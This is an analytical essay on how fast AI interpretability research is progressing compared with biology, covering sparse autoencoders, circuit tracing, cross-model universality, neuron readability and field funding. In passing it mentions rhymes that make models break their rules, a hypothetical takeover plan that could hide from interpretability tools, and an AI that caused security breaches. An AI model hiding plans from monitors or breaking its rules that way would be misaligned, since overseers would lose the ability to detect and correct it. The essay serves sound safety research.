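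Olds and Milner found in 1953 that electrically stimulating certain areas of a rat's brain acts as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963. Pope thinks that anyone who judged by the record of neural network interpretability would not have predicted this. According to him, the technique has worked in every vertebrate tested. He concludes that evolution produced partly interpretable brains without selecting for interpretability, and that engineers who aim for interpretable systems ought to do better.

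Yudkowsky and Soares, as described earlier, take neuroscience's lead as a sign that networks are hard.

To decide between these readings, we would need to know why neuroscience was ahead. Pope considers four explanations:

- Larger or more robust networks may be easier to interpret.
- Brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size.
- The results about brains may be less impressive than they look, because of publication bias and overselling.
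- Neuroscientists may simply have put in more effort.

If effort explains most of the lead, the lead should shrink as more people work on networks, and we can infer little from it about how hard networks are to interpret. We could check this by comparing what the two fields achieved per researcher-year. If brains are easier to interpret, Yudkowsky and Soares are right about today's networks, but Pope could still be right because his main claim is about networks that people could build.

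Pope thinks common training methods make networks harder to read. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off some neurons during training. If it switches off 10 percent, a concept stored in a single neuron disappears a tenth of the time. To lose the concept no more than once in a thousand times, the network must spread it over at least three neurons, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Brains have much sparser connections than artificial networks and use more energy when more neurons are active. He suspects that both features keep concepts more concentrated in brains.

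This part of the disagreement is testable. Pope suggests retraining a language model with different architectures and settings, then measuring how far researchers can suppress a known fact by turning down the neurons associated with it. If brain-like networks were much easier to manipulate at the same level of performance, that would support his explanation. He warns that training a network to do well on such a measure might raise the score without making the network easier to interpret. It would also help to run a version of his thought experiment in which researchers try to find a trained agent's reward signal using ten coarse probes.

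Olds and Milner's result also doesn't clearly put neuroscience ahead. They found where to apply a current to change an animal's behaviour, but did not explain how the brain computes reward. Researchers can do comparable things with neural networks. Pope himself describes a 2021 study that found neurons associated with facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", and altered a model so that it treated London as the capital instead. If this is a similar achievement, neither side can infer much from neuroscience's supposed lead.

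### Finding the right concepts

For much of the 75 years before Avery's experiment in 1944, biologists had DNA in their laboratories but mostly expected genes to be made of protein. Neural network researchers could easily face a similar delay, because they do not yet agree on what they are looking for.

"Feature" still has no agreed formal definition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists finding one among the field's open problems, along with working out when four common assumptions are true. Researchers assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activity, that each feature or circuit is located in a particular part of the network, that each matters for only a small fraction of inputs, and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. Researchers who rely on one of these assumptions where it is false may spend years describing the wrong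 objects.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values learn mostly different features. If rerunning the tool changes the list of features that much, some of them probably reflect the tool more than the network.

Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, even though their selectivity suggests that the classifier needs them. Saphra compares such neurons to vestigial structures in animals. Tests on the finished network can also mislead. If switching off a neuron makes a model bad at French, the neuron may store something about French, or it may merely interact with many other parts of the model.

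Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Ba and his colleagues used a kind of sparse autoencoder to separate the responses of dopamine neurons into two components, one for the value of a stimulus and one for how much it stands out. A person still has to label components like these, and Ba asks whether they are the true ones. Networks are much easier to measure than brains, so poor access can't be the whole reason both fields have this problem.

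Fast experiments help because researchers can discard bad concepts sooner. But nobody can say how many bad concepts they will have to discard, so there is no good way to estimate how many years this will save.

### Special cases

Other work is slow because there is so much of it. In 2019, biologists still had no experimental evidence for the function of about 1,600 *E. coli* genes. They knew what a gene was, but they had a great many to study, and learning what one does often tells you little about the next.

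*Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay, contrasts biology with physics. A gas contains a vast number of randomly moving molecules, but physicists can describe it with a few variables such as pressure and temperature. The essay likens research on features and circuits to biology. Sparse autoencoders produce millions of features, someone has to interpret each one, and the features can combine into an astronomical number of circuits.

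A model may use several mechanisms for even one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) identified the circuit that a model used for one variant of a task, then tested whether the same circuit explained the model's behaviour on another variant. Often it did not. In 7 of 136 pairs of variants, neither circuit worked for the other variant. Several of these pairs came from a standard test in which a model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, so an explanation of how the model handles one version of that test may not hold for the others.

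The essay's author hopes that researchers will find simple laws that cover many of these cases. A commenter replies that dangerous failures may be exactly what such laws leave out. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to break its rules, a variable that averages over millions of parameters will not reveal the weakness. This seems right for safety. Laws about averages could still tell researchers where to look, but someone would have to examine the details. Many people can at least examine different cases at once, which is harder when everyone is waiting for a new concept.

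### A subject that keeps changing

Biologists could work through *E. coli*'s genes slowly because the bacterium would stay much the same. Today's laboratory fruit flies are practically the same as the ones geneticists studied a century ago, so old results are still useful.

Frontier models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of language models into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much longer than three months. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's report on Epoch's analysis, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change hands about seven times while a team spent a year explaining the model that held it at the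 start.

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The index measures what models can do, and a new leader may have much the same internal structure as the model it replaced. Some new models are older ones with further training. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that further training often strengthens existing mechanisms without replacing them. Models with public parameters also remain available after more capable ones appear. Researchers still study GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, much as biologists study flies.

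Biologists learned a lot about humans from flies because the two share many genes. Most circuit research has used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Whether it matters that new models keep replacing old ones depends on how much of what researchers learn from small or old models is also true of large, new ones.

### Do findings carry over between models?

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) defines the universality hypothesis as the claim that separate networks trained on similar data converge on a common set of concepts and circuits. If it is true, some of the work of explaining networks may need to be done only once, as with deciphering the genetic code. Otherwise, researchers may have to start again with each model.

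Trott points out that researchers have no agreed theory of when a finding about one model should hold for another. They have not even settled what it means for two models to have the same circuit. He suggests comparing components by what they do, when they appear in training, where they are in the network, how they connect to other components, and what shape they take in the network's mathematical space.

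Trott's own experiment covered four model sizes, with nine training runs of each size, all on the same data. He looked for attention heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. Attention heads are components that draw information from earlier tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their positions in the network varied more than their timing, so a researcher could predict fairly well when such a head would appear but would still have to search for it. These heads are also about the simplest component one could choose, and Trott measured what they attended to but did not test what the rest of the network did with the information.

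Individual neurons match poorly between copies of a model trained from different random starts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five such copies of the smallest GPT-2 model. They recorded every neuron's activity over 5 million tokens and looked for its closest match in another copy. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation with that match was at least 0.5 higher than with the best match in a scrambled version of the same layer. About 5.7 percent of neurons passed at the latest stage of training they examined. The figure was 11.3 percent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 percent with 0.6.

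Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the few universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others, about 94 percent of the total, changed them little. If that holds up, researchers could learn a lot from a small, shared part of the network. But it is surprising that a model could lose so many neurons and behave almost as before, so other researchers should check the result.

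Features may be better to compare than neurons, since most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Ognev and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder for four models of about a billion parameters each, all from different families. They gave all four the same text and lined up the places where the models had read the same passage. Each model had its own encoder, which converted the model's activity into scores on a shared list of features, and its own decoder, which reconstructed that activity from the highest-scoring features.

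The shared list accounted for 80.3 percent of the variation in the models' activity on average, almost as much as the 83.1 percent for separate autoencoders. Descriptions of the features also carried over from one model to another, and the team could attach new models without changing the list. Researchers might therefore be able to label one list and reuse it for many models, which would save a great deal of work.

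However, some of the agreement between the models was built in, because training rewarded the system when features scored from one model's activity could reconstruct another's. The result therefore does not show that the models would have arrived at the same features on their own. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared list can be learned for the models they tested. When they trained a separate autoencoder for each model and matched the features afterwards, the correlations between models were much weaker.

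The results for circuits are also mixed. Shao and colleagues tried to predict a circuit in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from the corresponding circuit in a 1-billion-parameter one. They scored each of the small model's 528 components for its importance to a task, then used a table of learned weights to convert these into scores for the large model's 700 components. To learn the weights, they ran the large model with a mixture of its normal activity and its activity on a corrupted prompt, keeping more of the normal activity in components with higher predicted scores. They adjusted the weights to bring the output close to normal while keeping normal activity in as few components as possible.

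They judged a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance survives when only the circuit works normally:

faithfulness = (circuit's performance − corrupted performance) ÷ (full model's performance − corrupted performance)

Each score below is this value averaged over circuits of different sizes. A random conversion scored 0.25 on every task. For each prediction, Shao and colleagues learned the weights from the other five tasks.

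| Task | Circuit found directly in the large model | Circuit predicted from the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The predicted circuits did better on average, scoring 0.44 against 0.38, but the whole advantage comes from arithmetic, where the direct method did hardly better than chance. The weights for addition had also been learned partly from subtraction, and vice versa. On the other four tasks the direct method was slightly ahead, averaging 0.44 against 0.41. A score of 0.41 is still respectable for predictions from a model a third of the size. But prediction worked less well when the gap in size was larger, and much less well on another family of models,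 Qwen-2.5.

Other studies also find differences between model families. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) measures overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. It reports overlaps of 0.38 to 0.73 across model families, with the highest for arithmetic, and 0.67 to 0.82 between a 7-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These figures depend on how the researchers matched features between the models before counting connections. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports different circuits in three models of about a billion parameters with different architectures, and warns that if the same is true of frontier models, researchers will have to analyse each one separately.

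How similar two networks appear may also depend on the measure. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of Mamba, a newer type of language model, reports that only 5 percent of features were transferable between architectures. Yet Shao and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found similar mechanisms in Mamba and in transformers, the standard architecture. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, found that the ranking of languages by how much circuitry they share was the same across models, but the amounts differed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes evidence that networks' internal activity becomes more alike as they grow larger and more capable, but adds that this depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

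On this evidence, a finding about one model helps researchers decide where to look in another, especially within the same family. They will not have to start from nothing every seven weeks, but they will have to check whether earlier findings hold in each new model. Most of these experiments also used models far smaller than the ones that matter most for safety.

### A theory of training as a shortcut

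Researchers might have to check less if they knew why networks develop the structures they do. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Saphra adapts this to AI, where she says nothing makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters during training. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. Saphra and her colleagues saw something like this in one type of language model, where an internal structure formed just before the model became much better at difficult grammar.

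She also uses the differences between training runs as evidence. When a structure and a behaviour vary together across many runs, with everything else held constant, they are probably linked. But few people outside the companies can study large models this way, since they would need several runs and snapshots from each. They might need very early snapshots, because *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* says that some basic circuits form within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training.

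Biology's history suggests that even a correct theory of training would leave a lot of work to do. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, before almost all the discoveries described in the last section. Biologists did not learn from his theory that genes are made of DNA or what was wrong with sickle-cell haemoglobin. The theory did explain why findings carry over between species. A yeast gene that resembles a human gene often does a similar job because both descend from the same ancestor.

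Networks trained separately have no common ancestor, so any similarity between them is more like convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar solutions to the same problem. Birds and bats both have wings, but the bones are arranged differently. Trott's attention heads fit this pattern, since they did the same thing at about the same stage of training but were in different places. A theory of training would have to predict which similarities will appear and how detailed they will be.

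There is already one good example of a theory that does this, although it concerns how to train networks and says nothing about what they represent. Engineers have to choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. With the usual settings, the best rate changes as networks get wider, so a rate that works for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Theorists split the rate into a constant and a power of the network's width:

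learning rate = constant × width^c

They then worked out how to choose the exponents for this and related settings so that very wide networks still learn new features. With the right exponents, the best constant stays nearly the same as the width increases, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. A comparable result for features or circuits would let researchers know in advance which findings from small models would hold for frontier models.

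No one has such a result. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* expects a theory of training to mostly describe averages over a whole network, and concedes that it would be too low-level to explain on its own what features mean. Such a theory could help by defining "feature" precisely and by showing in what sense differently trained models learn the same things. The paper lists both among the problems it expects researchers to solve in the next decade, or by about 2036.

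## How fast interpretability has moved so far

Interpretability researchers have been publishing for more than a decade, so we can judge their pace directly instead of inferring it from biology. How fast they seem to move depends on what we count. They went from finding thousands of features to over 30 million within fifteen months, and they took much less time than biologists to explain their first mechanisms. But they have traced very few of the circuits they expect a large model to contain, and every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests one leading researcher can think of.

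### Counting features

Features are the easiest thing to count. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to find thousands of them in a language model with a single layer. In 2024 their company, Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found over 30 million. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more, so the share found so far would be about

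30 million ÷ 1 billion = 3 percent

at best. Claude 3 Sonnet is not a small model, so the true share is probably lower. The billion is only a guess, though, and some features may be beyond the reach of current methods. Dean Ball, in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), quotes Chris Olah's remark that a large fraction of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

If the number of features had kept multiplying as it did between October 2023 and the end of 2024, it would have reached a billion about six months later. This growth is weak evidence of better understanding, because researchers choose in advance how many features the autoencoder will produce, and a higher number partly reflects a bigger computing budget.

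The long lists have also been less useful than people hoped. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap lyrics on Stanford's website, mentions a similarly poor result on AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of detecting and controlling concepts in a model.

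A correct label such as "Texas" describes roughly when a feature is active, but not which earlier features activated it or what the model does with it afterwards. To explain that mechanism, researchers have to trace the circuit, as they did for the question about Dallas.

### Tracing circuits

By Amodei's account, researchers explained their first circuits between 2014 and 2020, in image models. For example, they found that a car-detecting neuron combines activity from wheel detectors below the car with other visual signals. That took at most six years, compared with the 47 between Herrick's report of sickle-shaped cells and Ingram's discovery of the altered amino acid. The problem was also easier, because people readily recognise visual features such as wheels.

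Language models were harder to interpret. In 2022 researchers traced how a small one completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The circuit they found contained more than two dozen attention heads, a lot for such a simple behaviour. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and the researchers did not try to explain the layers that contain the neurons. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, discusses the result in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

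Gao's team has since trained language models in which most connection weights are zero. In these sparse models, the team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with only half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao says a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

Gao's team also used a somewhat harder test. To check whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers took the averages from sentences like those in the test, which can leave information about the task in the parts they meant to switch off. Gao's team took them from the whole range of the model's training text.

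Going from 1,500 parts to six in three years is less impressive than it would be if both teams had studied the same model. Gao's team built new models designed to be easy to read, which he concedes makes the comparison harder. Even in those models, randomly chosen neurons are much less readable than the ones in the circuits his team isolated. He guesses that researchers can extend the method to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse model to a small slice of an ordinary one.

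Researchers have had to accept less complete explanations of large models. In 2023 a DeepMind team studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that this took months of intensive work, and that the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Anthropic's researchers did better in March 2025 with a new tool for tracing circuits. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how they asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model was already considering rhyming words at the break between the lines, and it planned the second line around "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Amodei wrote the next month that nobody could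 have traced a network's thoughts like this a year earlier. Gao regards the method as another route to ambitious interpretability, one that gives up some rigour to work on frontier models.

We can roughly estimate how long the remaining tracing would take. Suppose a model contains millions of circuits, as Amodei expects, and each takes one person a day to trace, as in Gao's sparse models. A million circuits would take a million working days, which is about 4,000 years for one person or 40 years for a hundred researchers. If each circuit took one person three months, the hundred researchers would need 2,500 years.

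Later circuits should take less time to trace than early ones, because some will probably share components or follow patterns that researchers already know. No one has measured how much time this saves, but the saving would have to be enormous to make tracing by hand practical for a frontier model.

### Stricter tests

A circuit can look convincing but leave out something important, so the pace of progress also depends on how demanding the tests are. Gao describes two kinds of test that he would like researchers to work towards.

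One test is for explanations of features. Researchers would use a written explanation of a feature to predict when it will be active, replace the feature's real activity in the model with these predictions, and check whether the model works as well as before. The other test, causal scrubbing, is for explanations of circuits. Researchers replace activity from one input with activity from another wherever their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the model gets worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

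Researchers have to use weaker metrics. Gao writes that the strongest ones he and his colleagues can devise give "a score of precisely zero" to every existing technique. He thinks the field can still measure its progress by moving to stronger tests as its methods improve. But he also sees an incentive problem, because few people want to write a paper about a circuit that passes a harder test when it may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easy test.

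A score of zero also makes it impossible to work out a rate of progress, because two methods can both score zero when one is close to passing and the other is far from it. Even small models can be hard to interpret. In January 2026 a post titled *AlgZoo* presented models that nobody had yet interpreted, though they had fewer than 1,500 parameters. Frontier models have hundreds of millions of times as many.

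One commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, you would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer, which would require understanding the whole network. Approximate answers are difficult too. When researchers switch off one component, others sometimes compensate, so the effect doesn't reliably show what that component normally does. If the commenter is right, researchers may always score zero on the strongest tests, and what matters is how far they can get on the weaker ones.

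### Results that did not last

Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the field by what has survived later checks. They conclude that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work and millions of dollars. Besides Chinchilla and sparse autoencoders, they discuss three methods:

- Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, produces images that strongly activate a particular neuron. Some of the images showed recognisable things such as whiskers, but many were abstract, and neurons often responded to several unrelated things.
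- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, so they cannot have shown much about what the model had learned.
- For BERT, an early language model, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and found a clear pattern. In a 2021 study, the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text.

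This record is too selective to show that the returns are close to zero. Saliency maps, for instance, concern a model's inputs more than its internal mechanisms, so their failure is weak evidence about circuits. But several of these results looked convincing until somebody ran a stricter test, so a list of published discoveries will overstate how fast the field is moving. We should be equally cautious about the newest results, which other researchers have had only weeks to examine.

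Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that no short explanation of a large model could be complete. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph without losing the unusual cases where risks often arise. They seem right about a paragraph. But researchers could build a very long reference work and consult the relevant part, as biologists do with gene databases, though they would still need a way to tell which part was relevant.

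### Were neurons readable all along?

The standard view, described earlier, is that most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts because of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata makes the surprising argument that he and others misread the examples that persuaded the field of this. Cammarata helped produce the original evidence and now works at Goodfire. The company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, so it has a large financial stake in whether he is right.

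The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if the network had simply packed cats and cars into one neuron.

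Other neurons each respond to several different things, but Cammarata thinks those things are usually related. He describes a neuron in a language model that began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final behavior might think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other engineers had developed to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version, even though the size of the model and its training data had not changed. This fits Quintin Pope's suggestion, discussed in the last section, that design choices affect how readable a network is.

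For language models, Cammarata gives figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts each direction separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of these directions have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, his team on a similar project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model.

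Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) against reading this as a rise from 1.7 to 90 percent. One problem is that the two figures describe different models. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance could shift the estimate by about four percentage points either way, which is small next to the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent.

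The standard has changed as well. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, the 2023 project found short explanations that captured over half of the variation in a neuron's activity for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7 percent). Saying that a neuron has one main job is a looser claim. A neuron might respond strongly only to the *Titanic* and weakly to many other voyages, so that "*Titanic*" describes its main job well but explains less than half of the variation. Cammarata himself calls the percentage a rough guide, since it depends on how many weak responses one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

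*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, reports more careful measurements on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. To test the descriptions, they had another model use them to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and it was right 95 percent of the time.

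They also ran a test close to the one Gao wants for features. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that the method could have repaired. This is an advance, but the test replaced only one neuron at a time, and the errors could add up if researchers replaced thousands at once.

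The comparison with random text is also a fairly easy test, because a description can work well on average and still miss something rare. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes, and calling it a Colorado neuron would be right nearly all the time. Their descriptions went beyond summarizing the examples, since they could use them to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This gives some protection against the problem that affected BERT.

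Shone and Dunlap (2026), both of Anthropic, found results similar to Goodfire's. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* looks at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a model with 8 billion parameters helps to produce the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

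They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons are generally related to the fact. In a second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### From readable neurons to readable models

Critics mostly accept that neurons are easier to read than people thought, but they doubt that this does much to explain a whole model. According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks, and a researcher who had labelled both correctly would notice nothing wrong. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda also thinks Cammarata's standard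 for saying a neuron has a single meaning is too loose, and that he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

When Tigges and colleagues switched off all but the most active 7.8 percent of neurons for each token, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that most neurons do little for any given token.

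inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, keeping as many neurons as each needed to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families where inneratom-ai could make this comparison, by between 1.4 and 6 times.

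So even with a perfect label for every neuron, a complete account of how the largest Gemma model chose one word could run to 286,000 entries. Researchers would need to group them into larger steps, which is the purpose of circuit tracing. inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8 percent figure is too low, because Tigges and colleagues had left one part of the model permanently switched on. Once that part is included, the model needs about 12 percent of its active neurons.

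It is also unclear whether these findings apply to the most important models. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including the open model Kimi K3. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the companies can check models whose architecture is secret. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which gives no calculation for the figure. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and hardly any of the ways in which neurons work together.

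If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers left a mistake uncorrected for years, even though their experiments are fast, because nobody thought to run the right one. He and Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition in 2019, and he published his correction in 2026. In the meantime, much of the field built tools to untangle neurons that may not have been very tangled. Researchers could have re-examined the cat and car neuron at any time, and Cammarata says he recognised the V shape almost as soon as he spent a few seconds looking for a single explanation.

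### How much is left

We get very different answers if we project each of these measures forward at its past pace. For neurons, we treat the 2023 and 2026 figures for GPT-2 XL in the table as comparable, which is generous.

| Measure | Record so far | Time left at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Features found | Thousands in 2023 and over 30 million in 2024, out of perhaps a billion | About 6 months from the end of 2024 |
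| Neurons explained in GPT-2 XL | 1.7 percent in 2023, about 70 percent in 2026 | About 16 months |
| Circuits traced, at one day each | A small number, out of millions | 40 years per million circuits for 100 people |
| Circuits traced, at three months each | A small number, out of millions | 2,500 years per million circuits for 100 people |
| Score on the strongest tests | Zero | Impossible to calculate |

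The short times all come from counting parts, such as labelled features or neurons. The timing argument is about an understanding people could rely on to make advanced AI safe. They would need to know what the parts do together and whether the explanation leaves out anything dangerous, so circuits and strict tests matter more to the argument than the number of labelled parts.

If neurons turn out to be the right thing to study, interpretability may have reached its equivalent of 1953, when biologists discovered the double helix, only in 2026. Biologists took another 13 years to work out the genetic code. At that pace, interpretability would reach the equivalent step in 2039 instead of 2027, though better labels could still speed up the remaining work.

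Amodei is more optimistic. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He bases this on recent progress with circuits and on experiments in finding faults, but he does not show how they lead to those dates. His standard is also much lower than Gao's strongest tests, since he compares interpretability to an MRI scan, which can reveal a disease without explaining everything in the body. Anthropic's own goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

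Interpretability has clearly moved faster than biology on parts and single mechanisms, so the premise that the two fields move at a similar pace is wrong. For whole networks, there is no measured trend to compare with biology's. The closest substitute is the age of the models that researchers hope to explain fully. In December 2025, Gao thought that with better metrics the field could produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Researchers were then at least seven years behind the frontier, and the gap grows by a year for each year they don't succeed.

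## What more researchers and money could do

Interpretability is a very small field, so one reply to the timing argument is that a much larger effort could make as much progress in a few years as biology made in a century. That depends on how well researchers can divide the work and how many steps have to wait for earlier ones.

### The size of the field

In July 2025 Eric Ho of Goodfire, arguing for more investment in his own field, guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked full-time on interpretability. A separate count gives a similar number. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the full-time staff at each organisation that does technical AI safety research. The groups it classes under interpretability add up to 122 people, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire. That total excludes the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are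 listed under other headings. The estimates are based on team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and the analysis describes the final numbers as intuitive guesses. A commenter noticed that the latest revision had raised the estimates for past years, and suspected that the true current numbers were 50 to 100 percent higher than estimated. If that applies to interpretability, the 122 should be about 180 to 240.

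Yudkowsky and Soares guess, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 percent as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01 percent as much funding. That would mean a tenth as much funding per person. Combined with Ho's figure of about 150 interpretability researchers, their guess also implies that about 150,000 people worked on capabilities. This estimate is very rough because it divides one guess by another, but it suggests that there are enough people to increase interpretability staff a hundredfold, to 15,000, which would take about a tenth of the capabilities workforce.

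Investors have become more interested since then. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025 and raised another $150 million in February 2026. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. However, the purchase price would go to Goodfire's shareholders and would not itself pay for research.

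No one appears to have published a count of interpretability researchers for 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* finds that the number of people working in technical AI safety as a whole grew by about 21 percent a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate, interpretability would take 24 years to grow a hundredfold.

### Biology's century in researcher-years

Biology had far more people than AI interpretability has. According to the US National Academies, the United States had just over 40,600 basic biomedical scientists with PhDs in 1975 and nearly 93,000 in 1997. If their number grew by the same percentage each year, they did about 1.4 million researcher-years of work over those 22 years. A field of 150 people would need more than 9,000 years to match that.

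These figures leave out students, technicians and researchers in other countries. They may also overstate the growth, because the survey's method changed in 1993. But the workforce certainly grew a great deal, and *From goal to outcome* reports that the number of life-science PhDs working in the United States quadrupled over about 50 years.

Biologists did not spread their effort evenly over the century, because their numbers grew. The workforce grew by about 3.8 percent a year between 1975 and 1997, and assuming the same rate back to 1897 gives a rough total for the whole century. This is a strong assumption, though *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure, 4.3 percent a year, for research effort across the whole economy from 1930 to 2015. On this assumption, American biologists put in about 2.4 million researcher-years over the century, nearly 60 percent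 of them in the last 22 years. Only about 30 percent came before 1966, when biologists finished deciphering the genetic code.

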